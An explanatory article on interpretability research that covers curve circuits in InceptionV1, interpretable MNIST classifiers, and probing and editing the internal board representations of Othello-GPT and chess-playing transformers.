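Multiplying weights together introduces a different kind of error. The connection from 3a to a curve detector in 3b has two steps. A first convolution compresses the 3a activations into fewer channels, which pass through a ReLU, and then a five-by-five convolution produces the 3b unit's sum. To get a single grid of 25 weights, the researchers multiply the two sets of weights and skip the ReLU. Suppose an early curve unit with an activation of 1 has a weight of 0.5 onto a compressed channel, and the channel has a weight of 4 onto the curve detector. The diagram shows a weight of 0.5 × 4 = 2. But if other inputs lower that channel's sum by 0.8, the sum is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, the ReLU outputs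 0, and the early curve unit contributes nothing through that channel.

The same shortcut affects the attribution method that helped show that unit 3b:379 responds to the edges of clocks, not to clocks as such. That method multiplies the 3a activations by the weights, which treats the 3b sum as a linear function of 3a. The approximation may well be good for clear curves, which drive the relevant channels well above zero, but it's less reliable for weak activations.

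The choice of units is also open to question. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the network and found curve features that closely match the known curve units, plus others that respond at orientations where no unit does. A circuit drawn only between single units would leave out the additional features. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) argues that the units and the autoencoder features are both fragments of one object. Its method groups several directions into a block, and a single block stays active for curves of every orientation, with the position within the block recording the orientation. On this account, some units respond to two opposite orientations because they read a component of the block that repeats every 180 degrees.

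If that is right, the ten detectors are samples from a continuous quantity. The account of the weights would still hold, but it would be more compact, because the equivariance would describe one operation on orientation and each of the ten rotated grids would show that operation at a different angle.

Polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things, cause the most trouble because the rest of the analysis depends on giving each unit a name. If two connected units each have five meanings, the weight between them could represent 25 different connections. For example, a large weight from a dog-and-car unit to a later unit could help the later unit detect trucks or terriers, or it could activate that unit for both when only one is useful. Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage in the early layers.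 If the understood units were scattered at random, both ends of a connection would have a clear label in about 9% of cases across the network and 64% in the early layers. This fits with the best-understood circuit being the curve circuit, which is in the early layers.

Pruning can partly separate the meanings of a mixed unit. The 2022 pruning study compared the connections that one unit needs for images of terriers with those it needs for images of metal cylinders, and used random halves of the mixed images as a control. The two random halves gave nearly the same subcircuit, as expected if image content separates the connections. So a mixed unit can get its two meanings from different sources. Another approach is to train networks with few weights from the start, as the OpenAI team later did with its Python models.

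### Digit classifiers

The usual first example in a course on neural networks is a classifier for MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. Although teachers often suggest they might, simple networks often don't learn to detect short edges in the first layer and assemble them into loops and strokes in later layers, and nothing in training forces them to.

These classifiers are usually fully connected, meaning that every neuron has a weight for each of the 784 pixels, so one can display a neuron's weights as a picture. *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (2025) says that such networks do not appear interpretable, and demonstrates this with a single layer that maps 784 pixels to 10 scores. Trained with the standard loss, the layer reached 92.50% accuracy, and its weights bore little resemblance to digits. Trained with a different loss, under which the weights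 for each class settle near a typical image of that class, it reached 92.49%, and its weights looked like the digits. Most weights at the edge of the image were almost exactly zero in the second model but not in the first.

The two scores are practically identical, so accuracy puts little constraint on what the weights look like. If a pixel at the border is blank in every training image, for example, its weight never affects the output, and the standard training rule leaves it at its random starting value. In photographs, by contrast, every pixel varies. *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) found units that resemble edge, ridge, corner and blob detectors in the first layer of an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

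Digit classifiers can have readable weights if the researcher picks the right architecture. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, replaced the usual nonlinear function with a multiplication. Each hidden neuron computes two weighted sums of the input and multiplies them. The score for a digit then depends only on products of pairs of inputs, and a standard piece of linear algebra, the eigendecomposition, rewrites it exactly as

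score = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

Each v is an eigenvector, a pattern over the input x, and its eigenvalue λ sets how strongly a match counts for or against the digit. For example, a neuron that multiplies two pixels computes x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². The first pattern adds to the output when both pixels are on, and the second subtracts from it when they differ. For x = (3, 1), this gives 4 − 1 = 3, the same as 3 × 1.

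On MNIST, only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues for a digit are far from zero, and the leading patterns are interpretable. For the digit 5, the first two positive patterns detect the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two detect the bottom part. Negative patterns detect features of other digits. The strongest one for 4 covers the place where an added stroke would turn the 4 into a 9. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, the patterns are localised edge detectors, such as one for the gap between trouser legs.

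The patterns depended heavily on regularisation, meaning methods that discourage a network from fitting accidents in its training data. Without it, the leading patterns concentrated on a few odd pixels near the border. Adding random noise to the training images removed most of this and gave patterns that look like digits. An earlier paper on the same method, *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), had credited both noise and weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, with making features more interpretable. Pearce and colleagues separated the two effects and found that noise cleans up the patterns, while weight decay mostly reduces how many of them matter. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, had no noticeable effect even at rates above one half. Pearce and colleagues write in the main text that noise also leaves fewer important patterns, but report in an appendix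 that it leaves more.

Pictures that look like digits may not reflect what the network relies on, as the optimised images of the response tests showed. Pearce and colleagues have stronger evidence that their patterns matter. Keeping only a handful of patterns per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. They also computed masks from the weights alone that change the network's answer when added to an image. One of these, built from a pattern for the digit 3, caused many more errors than the same mask with its pixels shuffled. For a network trained without regularisation, they could put the whole mask on border pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of images.

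Pearce and colleagues also tested their method on a task with a known answer, taken from a public challenge. The network had to output "true" for images that closely resemble one particular handwritten 1 or its photographic negative. Earlier solvers had needed the dataset and a hint. When Pearce and colleagues trained their own kind of network on the task, the hidden 1 appeared as the leading pattern, and nearly all the other eigenvalues were close to zero. They could not apply the method to the network in the original challenge. The method's main weakness is that it works on networks designed to be interpretable, and InceptionV1, which uses ReLUs, isn't one.

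Deep networks are also harder to analyse. In a shallow network, the ten digit scores supply the output directions, but in the middle of a deep network someone has to find meaningful directions first. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (2025) extends the approach to three layers and to SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Discarding about 70% of the model's internal dimensions did not reduce its accuracy, which was about 85%, a modest figure for this dataset. The remaining input patterns include both edge detectors and rough digits. Pearce and colleagues also warn that a pattern may not have a single meaning, because the method forces the patterns for each output to be at right angles to one another, and the features that a network has learned need not be.

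## Reading an Othello board out of a model that sees only moves

To label a unit in an image classifier, a researcher has to judge by eye whether a photograph contains a curve or a dog's head. In Othello, a short program can work out the true board and check every answer a probe gives. The probe's score is harder to interpret, because the probe also learns from its own training examples, so part of the score may come from that learning and not from the network.

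### The game and the legal-move test

An Othello game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4, where the letter gives the row and the digit the column. Black moves first. The line that traps a disc may run horizontally, vertically or diagonally, but cannot have gaps. A player who cannot trap a disc misses a turn, and the game ends when neither player can move. The player with more discs wins.

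Two moves are enough to show why the board is hard to recover from the move list. Suppose black opens with C5. This traps the white disc on D5 between C5 and E5, so it turns black. White replies with C6, which traps D5 on the diagonal between C6 and E4 and turns it white again. D5 has changed colour twice, but the model receives only the tokens C5 and C6. It has no token for D5 because nobody can play on a centre square.

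Li and colleagues trained one version of Othello-GPT on 20 million random games and another on championship games. The championship games came from two websites, 7,605 from one and 132,921 from the other, and a fifth of them were held out for validation. The researchers gave each version the first part of games it had not seen and checked whether its most probable next move was legal. That move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the version trained on random games, 5.17% for the one trained on championship games, and 93.29% for an untrained copy.

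To test whether the model had memorised games, Li and colleagues retrained it on 20 million new games, none of which opened with C5. Black has four possible opening moves (C5, D6, E3 and F4), so this left out a quarter of the game tree. Only 0.02% of the retrained model's moves were illegal, although none of the test sequences had occurred in its training. Some of the boards may have occurred, since different move orders can lead to the same position, but the model is given only moves.

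This rules out memorised sequences, but the model could still be using a shortcut. Late in a game, for example, most empty squares are legal moves, so a model that only kept track of the empty squares would often be right. To find out whether the model represents the board internally, researchers have to look at its activations.

### What the first probes found

A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer. Li and colleagues allowed three answers per square: black, white and empty. The probe for one square is therefore a matrix W with three rows of 512 weights, and its output is

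p(x) = softmax(Wx),

where x is the residual stream at the latest move. The softmax function turns any list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For example, the scores (2, 1, 0) become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training adjusts only W and leaves the network as it is.

A nonlinear probe has an extra step in the middle:

p(x) = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x)).

It computes a set of weighted sums, applies a ReLU, and then takes weighted sums of the results. This lets it respond to combinations of activations that no single weighted sum can pick out.

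Li and colleagues trained both kinds of probe on every layer of three networks. The table gives the lowest error rate each kind reached in any layer.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. Probes on the untrained network do much better, because even random weights preserve some information about which moves occurred, so the untrained network is the more important comparison. Training the network on random games lowered the linear probe's error by only about 6 percentage points, but lowered the nonlinear probe's by almost 24. The nonlinear probes on the trained and untrained networks have the same form, so the difference in their error must come from the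 network.

The nonlinear probes' error was 11.3% after the first layer, fell to 1.7% after the seventh, and rose to 4.6% after the eighth, from which the model computes its move. The probes did best on squares that had been in their current state for some time but not too long. Li and colleagues took this to mean that the model takes a while to update a square and later loses some of the information.

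They concluded that the model's representation of the board is nonlinear "in an essential way". But their figures also allow a different reading. If 47% of the squares are occupied, a probe that recognised every empty square but guessed the colour of each disc at random would be wrong 23.5% of the time. The linear probes on the best model were wrong between 20.4% and 23.1% of the time, which is hardly better. Whether a square is occupied is easy to read off, because it depends only on whether its token has appeared, so the linear probes were failing on colour.

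### Mine and yours

Nanda and colleagues replaced the probe's labels "black" and "white" with "mine", for discs belonging to the player whose turn it was, and "yours", for the opponent's discs. On the same model, a linear probe for black, white and empty reached about 75% accuracy. Linear probes with the new labels reached 90.9% at the earliest point tested and 99.6% near the end of the network. Both kinds of probe had three possible answers for each square and the same number of weights.

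The labels matter because the colour of a disc depends on two things at once. Black moves on odd turns, so on those turns a black disc is "mine", and on even turns it is "yours". Let t be +1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. Let m be +1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours". There are four cases:

| Turn | t | Disc | m | Colour | m × t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
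| odd (black to play) | +1 | mine | +1 | black | +1 |
| odd (black to play) | +1 | yours | −1 | white | −1 |
| even (white to play) | −1 | mine | +1 | white | −1 |
| even (white to play) | −1 | yours | −1 | black | +1 |

A disc is black when m and t agree and white when they differ, which makes colour an exclusive-or of the two. Suppose the network stores m and t along separate directions, and a linear probe tries to combine them into a score, w₁m + w₂t + c, that is positive for black and negative for white. The two black cases require

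w₁ + w₂ + c > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + c > 0,

and adding these gives 2c > 0. The two white cases require

−w₁ + w₂ + c < 0 and w₁ − w₂ + c < 0,

and adding these gives 2c < 0. No choice of weights satisfies all four conditions, however long the probe trains.

A nonlinear probe can compute colour from m and t, because ReLU(m + t) + ReLU(−m − t) equals 2 in both black cases and 0 in both white ones. Li's nonlinear probes, unlike the linear ones, could therefore recover colour from a network that never stored it as a direction.

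Storing the board as "my" discs and "your" discs lets a network use the same weights to predict moves for black and white, because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found that linear probes succeed with labels relative to the player, even in a single-layer version of Othello-GPT.

Nanda and colleagues take the episode as a warning against projecting human preconceptions onto a network, such as the idea that black and white are the natural labels for the pieces. They offer a comparison from physics, in which a neuron that tracks the square of a distance represents squared distance linearly but distance nonlinearly. A linear probe may therefore fail only because the researcher was probing for the wrong quantity.

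The new labels also weaken an objection to the original result. *Emergent World Representations* relied on nonlinear probes, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such a probe might itself compute the board. To some extent it did, since it had to combine m with t. But a linear probe can only add up what is already in the activations, so the 99.6% is much harder to attribute to the probe.

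Nanda and colleagues also trained linear probes to identify the discs that the latest move had flipped. Few discs flip on any one move, so a probe that always predicted "not flipped" would have high accuracy. They therefore reported the F1 score, which is high only if the probe finds most of the flipped discs and wrongly marks few others. It reached 97 out of 100 in the later layers.

### How much the moves give away

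The baselines in the first two studies don't settle how good a score has to be. A score of 99.6% sounds decisive, but 75% may also sound respectable, and it means very little. Nanda and colleagues report that linear probes on an untrained network reach only 34–37%, which is worse than always answering "empty", so almost any trained network would look good by comparison.

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes a stricter comparison. Its floor is how well a predictor can do using only simple facts about the move list. For Othello, the strongest floor comes from a predictor that is told whether anyone has played on a square, which player did, and how long ago. This amounts to a board on which discs never change colour, so any accuracy above the floor has to come from working out the flips, which is the difficult part of the game.

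| Labels | Floor, without flips | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| black, white, empty | 80% | 74.5% | 89.2% |
| mine, yours, empty | 81% | 98.6% | 98.5% |

The linear probe for black and white scores below the floor, so a researcher could do better by ignoring the network and looking only at who played where. The nonlinear probe for black and white covers 45% of the distance between the floor and a perfect score, and the linear probe for "mine" and "yours" covers 92%. Garg also tested whether adding the activations to the placement facts made a linear probe more accurate. It raised accuracy by 18 points for "mine" and "yours" but did not improve it for black and white.

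His probes were trained on only about 4,700 positions per square, so they may understate how much board information the network contains. A predictor that guessed at flips by some rule of thumb would also set a higher floor. I don't expect either point to close the gap between 81% and 98.6%, but the exact share of 92% depends on both.

Garg also tested Othello-GPT on positions that come after a player has had to miss a turn. The move list has no token for a pass, so after one, whether the move number is odd or even no longer determines whose turn it is. The model predicted a legal move in 99.94% of all the positions he tested and in 98.67% of those that followed a pass.

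Even a perfect probe score would not show that the network uses the board. For example, a linear probe can identify the contents of about 73% of the squares from an untrained network's activations, yet 93% of the moves that network predicts are illegal. In the trained model, Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game the legal moves often become readable in an earlier layer than a fully correct board, so the model may be finding some moves without the whole board. To show that the network depends on what the probe reads, researchers have to intervene on the stored board.

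### What the probe directions have in common

A linear probe for the whole board consists of 64 × 3 = 192 directions, one for each pair of a square and a label. The list of directions does not show that "E6 is mine" and "E6 is empty" concern the same square, or that "E6 is mine" and "C4 is mine" concern the same label. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) tested whether directions for the same square, or for the same label, have a component in common.

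Their probe learns a vector r for each square, a vector f for each label, and a linear map that turns the activations into a small matrix B. The score for a square s and a label c is

score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f_c.

For example, suppose the squares E6 and C4 have r = (1, 0) and r = (0, 1), and the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" have f = (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 0). If E6 is mine and C4 is empty, B can store both facts as the rows (1, 1) and (−1, 0). To read E6, the probe takes the dot product of the first row with each label's f, which gives 2 for "mine", 0 for "yours" and −1 for "empty". For C4, the second row gives −1, −1 and 1. The correct label has the highest score for both squares.

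In the actual probe, the 64 squares share 52 dimensions, so their vectors must overlap, which is a form of superposition. The labels need two dimensions, one that mostly separates empty from occupied squares and one that mostly separates "mine" from "yours". This probe has 56,582 parameters, against 98,304 for the linear probe, and reaches the same 99% accuracy.

A probe with fewer parameters might work just because the 192 directions are partly redundant. Lee and colleagues tested this by compressing the linear probe with a standard method that does not separate squares from labels. With as many parameters as the tensor product probe, the compressed version reached only 85%, and it needed about one and a half times as many to reach 99%. The division into squares and labels therefore reflects real structure in the directions.

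The square vectors also reflect the shape of the board, which the model never saw. About 60% of the vectors nearest to a square's vector belong to its neighbours on the board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explains 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors are. Some of that could come from the probe or from the statistics of Othello positions, since neighbouring discs tend to change together. Lee and colleagues therefore trained the same probe on made-up activations, in which each square-label pair had its own random vector. Distance then explained 24% of the variation, or 3% when the squares' contents were random.

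So the network itself adds a good deal of the geometry, though not all of the 54%. Lee and colleagues show that one can rewrite the 192 directions in a more compact form, but they do not claim that Othello-GPT stores squares and labels separately or multiplies them together. The rewriting also requires a researcher to know in advance that the domain consists of squares and labels, and ordinary text does not come with such a description.

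### The same moves on different boards

In Othello the moves determine the board, so it is hard to tell whether a probe found the board in the network or worked it out from the moves. To get around this, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, changed the rules to create several games that use the same squares. They trained transformers of Othello-GPT's size on one game or on an equal mixture of two.

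One variant, NoMidFlip, follows the rules of Othello except that when a move traps three or more discs in a line, only the first and last flip. The same list of moves can therefore be legal in both games but lead to different boards. In DelFlank, the game starts from a different arrangement, a player may move next to any of their own discs, and trapped discs leave the board. A third variant, Iago, keeps the rules of Othello but shuffles the tokens, so the token for one square now stands for another.

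Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" worked on every variant, including in models trained on two games. The probe directions for ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means identical directions). For Iago the similarity was 0.03, as low as for random directions, but a single rotation in each layer raised it to 0.98. The same procedure raised the similarity of random directions only to 0.68. The model had learned one representation of the board and rotated it differently for the two sets of tokens.

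Chawla and colleagues estimated for each square how often Othello and NoMidFlip would give it different contents after the same moves. The more often the contents differed, the further apart the two probes' directions were for that square. In the last layer, this frequency explained 95% of the variation between squares in how far the probes differed. The model seems to store the board in mostly the same way for both games and to separate them mainly on the squares where they conflict.

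In the mixture of Othello and DelFlank, some lists of moves are legal in both games, but such lists soon become very rare as games get longer. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, Chawla and colleagues expect about 19,500 to still be legal in Othello at move 5, and about 19 at move 10. On lists legal in both games, a probe for the Othello board was about 99% accurate in the fifth layer, while the probe for the DelFlank board, which did well on ordinary DelFlank games, fell to about 67%.

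A short program could work out either board from those moves, so if the probes simply recomputed the board from traces of the move list, both should have done well. More likely, training almost never rewarded the model for keeping a DelFlank board on these lists, so it kept only the Othello one. Or the model might store the DelFlank board in some other form on such unusual input, which a probe trained on typical games would miss. In either case, the probe's score depends on what the model does with the moves, not only on what the moves imply.

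### A game with hidden cards

Othello players can see everything. In poker, each player holds private cards, so the moves in the record do not determine the full state of the game. The best a model can do is to spread its expectations over the possibilities. With z standing for the hidden state, the probability of the next token is

p(next | history) = Σ p(next | z, history) × p(z | history),

summed over every possible z. Suppose an opponent has a strong hand with probability 0.3 and would then raise 80% of the time, but would raise only 10% of the time with a weak hand. The probability of a raise is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. The set of probabilities p(z | history) is the belief state. In Othello, one board has a probability of 1 and all others have 0, so the belief state is just the board.

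Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, trained a model with the layout of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on more than two million simulated hands of six-player Texas hold'em. They first probed for the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair or three of a kind, which follows from the visible cards in the record. A linear probe identified the rank about 80% of the time and a nonlinear one about 98%. Li and colleagues found a similar gap, and here too a better choice of labels might close it. Information about the rank was already strong in the first layer. Since the cards are in the input, the nonlinear probe may be working out some of the ranks itself.

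They then probed for equity, a player's chance of winning, which they estimated by simulation. For this test they masked all private cards except one player's. The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with the simulated values, so they account for about 35% of the variation. Equity was easiest to read in the early layers and harder to read in later ones.

This is weaker evidence than the Othello results, and it concerns something narrower than a belief state. Equity is a single number, while a belief state assigns a probability to every combination of hidden cards. A player may have a 50% chance of winning because the opponent probably holds a middling hand, or because the opponent holds either a very strong or a very weak one. The equity is the same in both cases, but the opponent is likely to bet differently, and the model's task is to predict those bets.

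## Changing the model's internal board and tracing how it is computed

To test whether the model uses the board that probes read from it, researchers change how the activations represent one square and keep the input moves the same. If the later layers use the stored board, the model should predict the legal moves of the changed board, including any that are illegal on the real board.

### Two ways to flip a square

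Li and colleagues made the change through their nonlinear probe. This time they held the probe fixed and adjusted the activations x in small steps until the probe reported the new board B′:

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

L is the probe's loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the probe gives to the square's new contents, and α sets the step size. The derivative measures how fast the loss rises as each of the 512 numbers in x rises, so subtracting it from x lowers the loss.

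Nanda and colleagues replaced this procedure with one addition:

x′ = x + α p_d

Here p_d is the direction their linear probe learned for that square's new contents ("mine", "yours" or "empty"). To change E6 from "yours" to "mine", they added the direction for "E6 is mine" to the residual stream in each layer.

The two methods are closely related. If the probe in the first formula were linear, with a weight vector w for each possible answer, the step would work out as

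x′ = x + α (w_new − Σ p_c w_c),

where the sum runs over the three answers and p_c is the probability the probe gives to answer c. Suppose the probe gives "yours" 0.9 and "mine" 0.1, and the researcher wants "mine". The step then adds 0.9α(w_mine − w_yours), which is also a vector addition. With a nonlinear probe the best direction depends on the current activations, so the researcher has to recompute it at every step.

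Both teams scored edits the same way. If the changed board has N legal moves, they took the model's N most probable moves and counted the illegal ones among them plus the legal ones left out. Nanda and colleagues ran both methods on 1,000 positions and also tried erasing a previously played disc.

| Change to the board | No edit | Gradient steps | Vector addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
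| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Each wrong move counts twice, once for itself and once for the legal move it displaced. An average of 0.10 therefore means one wrong move in every 20 positions, compared with more than one per position without an edit.

Li and colleagues also tested 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach. The gradient edits left an average error of 0.06 on these, compared with 2.59 without an edit. On reachable boards the figures were 0.12 and 2.68. The training games contain no unreachable boards, so the model cannot have learned from examples what to predict on them.

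Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) replicated this result with a stricter check in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*. They flipped one disc after 20 real moves and searched exhaustively for a legal game that ends on the resulting board. They found one for 441 boards and showed that none exists for 555. They scored predictions on the affected squares from −1, which matches the original board, to +1, which matches the edited one. Without an edit the score was −0.93. Vector edits scored +0.79 on reachable boards and +0.84 on unreachable ones, and gradient edits did about as well. The edits became weaker or failed when they simplified the rules of Othello, although probes could still read the board.

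### Where in the network an edit works

Li and colleagues expected an edit to a single layer to fail because later layers also read unedited activations. In one example, the layer after the edit restored the disc's old colour. They therefore repeated the edit in every later layer, and the old colour stopped coming back. Starting after the fourth layer worked best. Edits that began earlier disturbed layers where the internal board was not yet reliable, and edits that began near the end left too little computation for the change to affect the predicted move.

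Brodjian and colleagues found that a single edit can change the model's internal board. They computed the smallest change to the activations that makes a linear probe read out the new board. This edit worked best after the fourth and fifth layers and failed from the sixth onward. They conclude that the earlier layers gather information from previous moves and compress it into a board, and that the later layers compute the legal moves from that board without using the move history again.

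They also trained a small network to do the reverse of the probe, producing a full activation vector from a board. They replaced the model's whole vector at the latest move with this network's output for an edited board, and the prediction still followed the edited board, with a score of +0.81. This is a larger change than adding a direction, which leaves the rest of the vector in place. The later layers can evidently compute most of the prediction from a vector that encodes the board and little else, although overwriting damaged the rest of the prediction somewhat more than the other edits did.

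Edits can also show which squares a prediction depends on. Li and colleagues edited the squares of a position one at a time and measured how much each edit lowered the probability of the model's preferred move. In the model trained on random games, nearly all the squares that mattered were ones that made the move legal. In the model trained on championship games, many others mattered too, which makes sense because a strong player considers the whole position.

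When a move traps discs along two lines at once, this method makes neither line seem to matter, because breaking either one alone leaves the move legal.

### A language model that plays chess

The Othello edits worked on the model trained on random games, but Nanda and colleagues had poor results on the one trained on human games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the human dataset was too small. He switched to chess, where far more games are available, and trained a model on 16 million human games from Lichess, about 120 times as many as in the human Othello dataset.

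Karvonen trained two transformers, one with 8 layers and 25 million parameters and one with 16 layers and 50 million, to predict the next character in chess games written in standard notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The vocabulary has only 32 characters, and nothing tells the models which of them refer to squares or pieces. The smaller model's moves were legal 99.6% of the time and the larger one's 99.8%. Against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, rated roughly 1,300, they scored 46% and 64%, counting a draw as half a win. Karvonen checked 100 of the games, and by the tenth turn none matched any game in the training data.

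Linear probes classified each square as empty or as holding one of six kinds of piece belonging to either player. Like Nanda and colleagues, Karvonen labelled pieces by whether they belonged to the player whose turn it was, and trained separate probes for white's and black's moves. On held-out games, the best probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the larger model and 99.1% in the smaller one, compared with about 75% for probes on untrained copies. The probes were most accurate at layer 6 of 8 in the smaller model and layer 12 of 16 in the larger one.

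Karvonen edited the model's internal board by deleting a piece that the model was about to move. For example, if the model was going to push the pawn on C2, he subtracted the direction for "my pawn on C2" from the residual stream in several layers and left the text of the game unchanged. He then sampled five moves and checked whether they were legal on a board without that pawn. He ran this test on 5,000 positions.

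| Model | Legal on the changed board, no edit | Legal on the changed board, with edit | Legal on the real board, with edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 41.0% | 90.4% | 81.8% |
| 16 layers | 40.5% | 92.0% | 85.4% |

The baseline of about 41% comes from positions in which the model would have moved another piece anyway. A vector that only stopped the model from moving the pawn would therefore also score well in the middle column. The last column shows that the edit does more than that. At least 6.6% of the larger model's moves were legal on the changed board but not on the real one, typically because a piece moved onto C2, the square the edit had emptied. An edit that only suppressed the pawn's moves should not make the model treat C2 as free.

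The edits had side effects. After Karvonen deleted the C2 pawn, the probe's readings of the other pawns also became less distinct. When he edited a single layer of the smaller model, the result depended heavily on which layer he chose. The best layer, in the middle of the network, gave 85.5% legal moves, while the first gave only 7.7% and the last 42.5%, which is hardly better than no edit. When Karvonen tried a range of strengths for each move and kept one that worked, the rate rose to about 98%. That figure is an upper bound, because he chose the strength after seeing the moves.

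Human games also contain information that random games lack, such as how good the players are. A linear probe could tell players rated below 1,550 from those above 2,050 with 90.5% accuracy on the larger model, compared with 69.3% on an untrained copy. Karvonen then averaged the activations separately over 2,000 games between strong players and 2,000 between weak ones, subtracted the weak average from the strong one, and added the resulting vector to the activations during play. In games that began with 20 random moves, this raised the larger model's score against Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2%. In ordinary games the score only rose from 69.6% to 72.3%, but subtracting the vector lowered it to 11.9%.

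The random openings probably look like beginners' play, so a model trained to imitate human games plays badly from them. The skill probe classified 99.4% of these games as low skill, which supports this reading. The vector therefore seems to restore playing strength that the model already had.

### The limits of chess edits

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) repeated the deletion test on a larger scale in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*. Their 12-layer model was trained on 94 million Lichess games, with each move given as a start square and an end square. They measured the share of the model's probability on tokens that fit a legal move, averaged over about 498,000 edits.

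Without an edit, the model assigned 99.7% of its probability to moves that were legal on the real board and 41.0% to moves that were legal with the piece deleted. After an edit using a linear probe's direction, it assigned 88.8% to moves that were legal on the changed board. The standard deviation was 19 points, so the edit failed badly in some positions.

Davis and colleagues also added random vectors of the same length as the probe's vector. The model's top choice stayed the same 98.75% of the time with these vectors, compared with 0.05% with the probe's. The effect therefore depends on the vector's direction, not its length. Neither Karvonen's test nor the Othello tests had shown this so clearly.

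In another control, they added the model's own activation vector from six tokens later in the same game to the current one. Only 62.0% of the model's predicted probability then fitted the later board, and only 55.0% fitted the current one. They conclude that such a vector carries too much information. But because they added the later vector instead of replacing the current one with it, the layers that followed received a mixture of two boards, so poor predictions for both are not surprising.

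In the same study, edits with sparse autoencoders barely improved on the 41.0% baseline. Davis and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer and derived editing vectors in two ways, by training a probe on the autoencoder's features and by comparing average features with and without a given piece. They attribute the poor results of both methods to the autoencoder's training objective, which rewards accurate reconstruction from few features but does not reward separating the pieces and squares of chess.

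They did not test that explanation. A simpler one is that the autoencoders may have discarded part of the board, since they used only about 14 features at a time on average and a chess position can have 32 pieces. Replacing the model's activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions also made its predictions noticeably worse. The result is good evidence against using these autoencoders for editing, but much weaker evidence against the method in general.

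Davis and colleagues also tested whether different move sequences that lead to the same board produce similar activations. They compared the activations of game records that end in the same position with those of random pairs. Cosine similarity was higher for the same-position records, by 0.04 at the input and by 0.70 after the last layer. They take this as support for reusing an edit wherever the same board occurs. But records that lead to the same position often contain the same moves in a different order, so the increase could partly reflect shared moves. Comparing same-position records with records whose final boards differ by one piece would be a harder test.

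The right strength for an edit also depends on the length of the game. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, found that the strength should shrink exponentially as the input gets longer to keep the model's output valid.

Edits to a chess concept are harder to check than edits to a piece. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) studied absolute pins, in which a piece cannot move because it shields its own king. A linear probe could identify pins in a chess transformer with 270 million parameters, and moving the activations along the pin direction changed the model's evaluation of the position. But two controls, one of them a placebo direction for a broader concept, weakened the conclusion that the change was specific to pins. Deleting a pawn can be checked against the legal moves without that pawn, but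 an edit along a pin direction has no exact correct answer, so the evidence depends much more on good controls.

### From the move list to the board

The residual stream is a sum of the components' outputs, so a researcher can also trace which component wrote a given part of the board. Nanda and colleagues started with the easiest part, whether a square is empty. A square is occupied once its token has appeared, so the model only has to carry each move forward to later positions, which attention does.

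They computed what a first-layer attention head would write to the stream if it attended to a given move. For A4, they multiplied the token's vector by the head's two weight matrices for reading and writing information, then compared the result with the probe's direction for "A4 is empty". The average cosine similarity over the 60 playable squares, using the best-matching head for each, was −0.862, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. The "empty" direction is therefore close to the reverse of "someone has played here". This calculation used only the weights and the probe, without running any games.

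Running the model on games gave the same result. The probe distinguished empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy before the first layer's attention and 98.9% immediately after it. Nanda and colleagues compared 4,569 game records that contained a given move with legal versions in which another move replaced it, and measured how much each first-layer head changed the probability that the square was empty. Some heads responded only if the player to move had played there, and others only if the opponent had.

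The attention patterns explain this difference. Some heads attend to every other move, and because players alternate, each of these heads gathers the moves of one player. Together, they give later layers a record of who played where, which is enough to label discs "mine" and "yours" if no disc ever changes colour.

The model must also work out which discs have been flipped. A program would start from the opening position and update the board after each move, but a transformer with 8 layers cannot make up to 60 updates one after another. Nanda and colleagues found a direction for "this disc flipped on the latest move", which suggests another way to track the colours. A disc's colour depends only on who made the last move that flipped it or, if none did, on who placed it. If the model works out the flipped discs at every position in the move list in parallel, a later position can look up the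 most recent flip.

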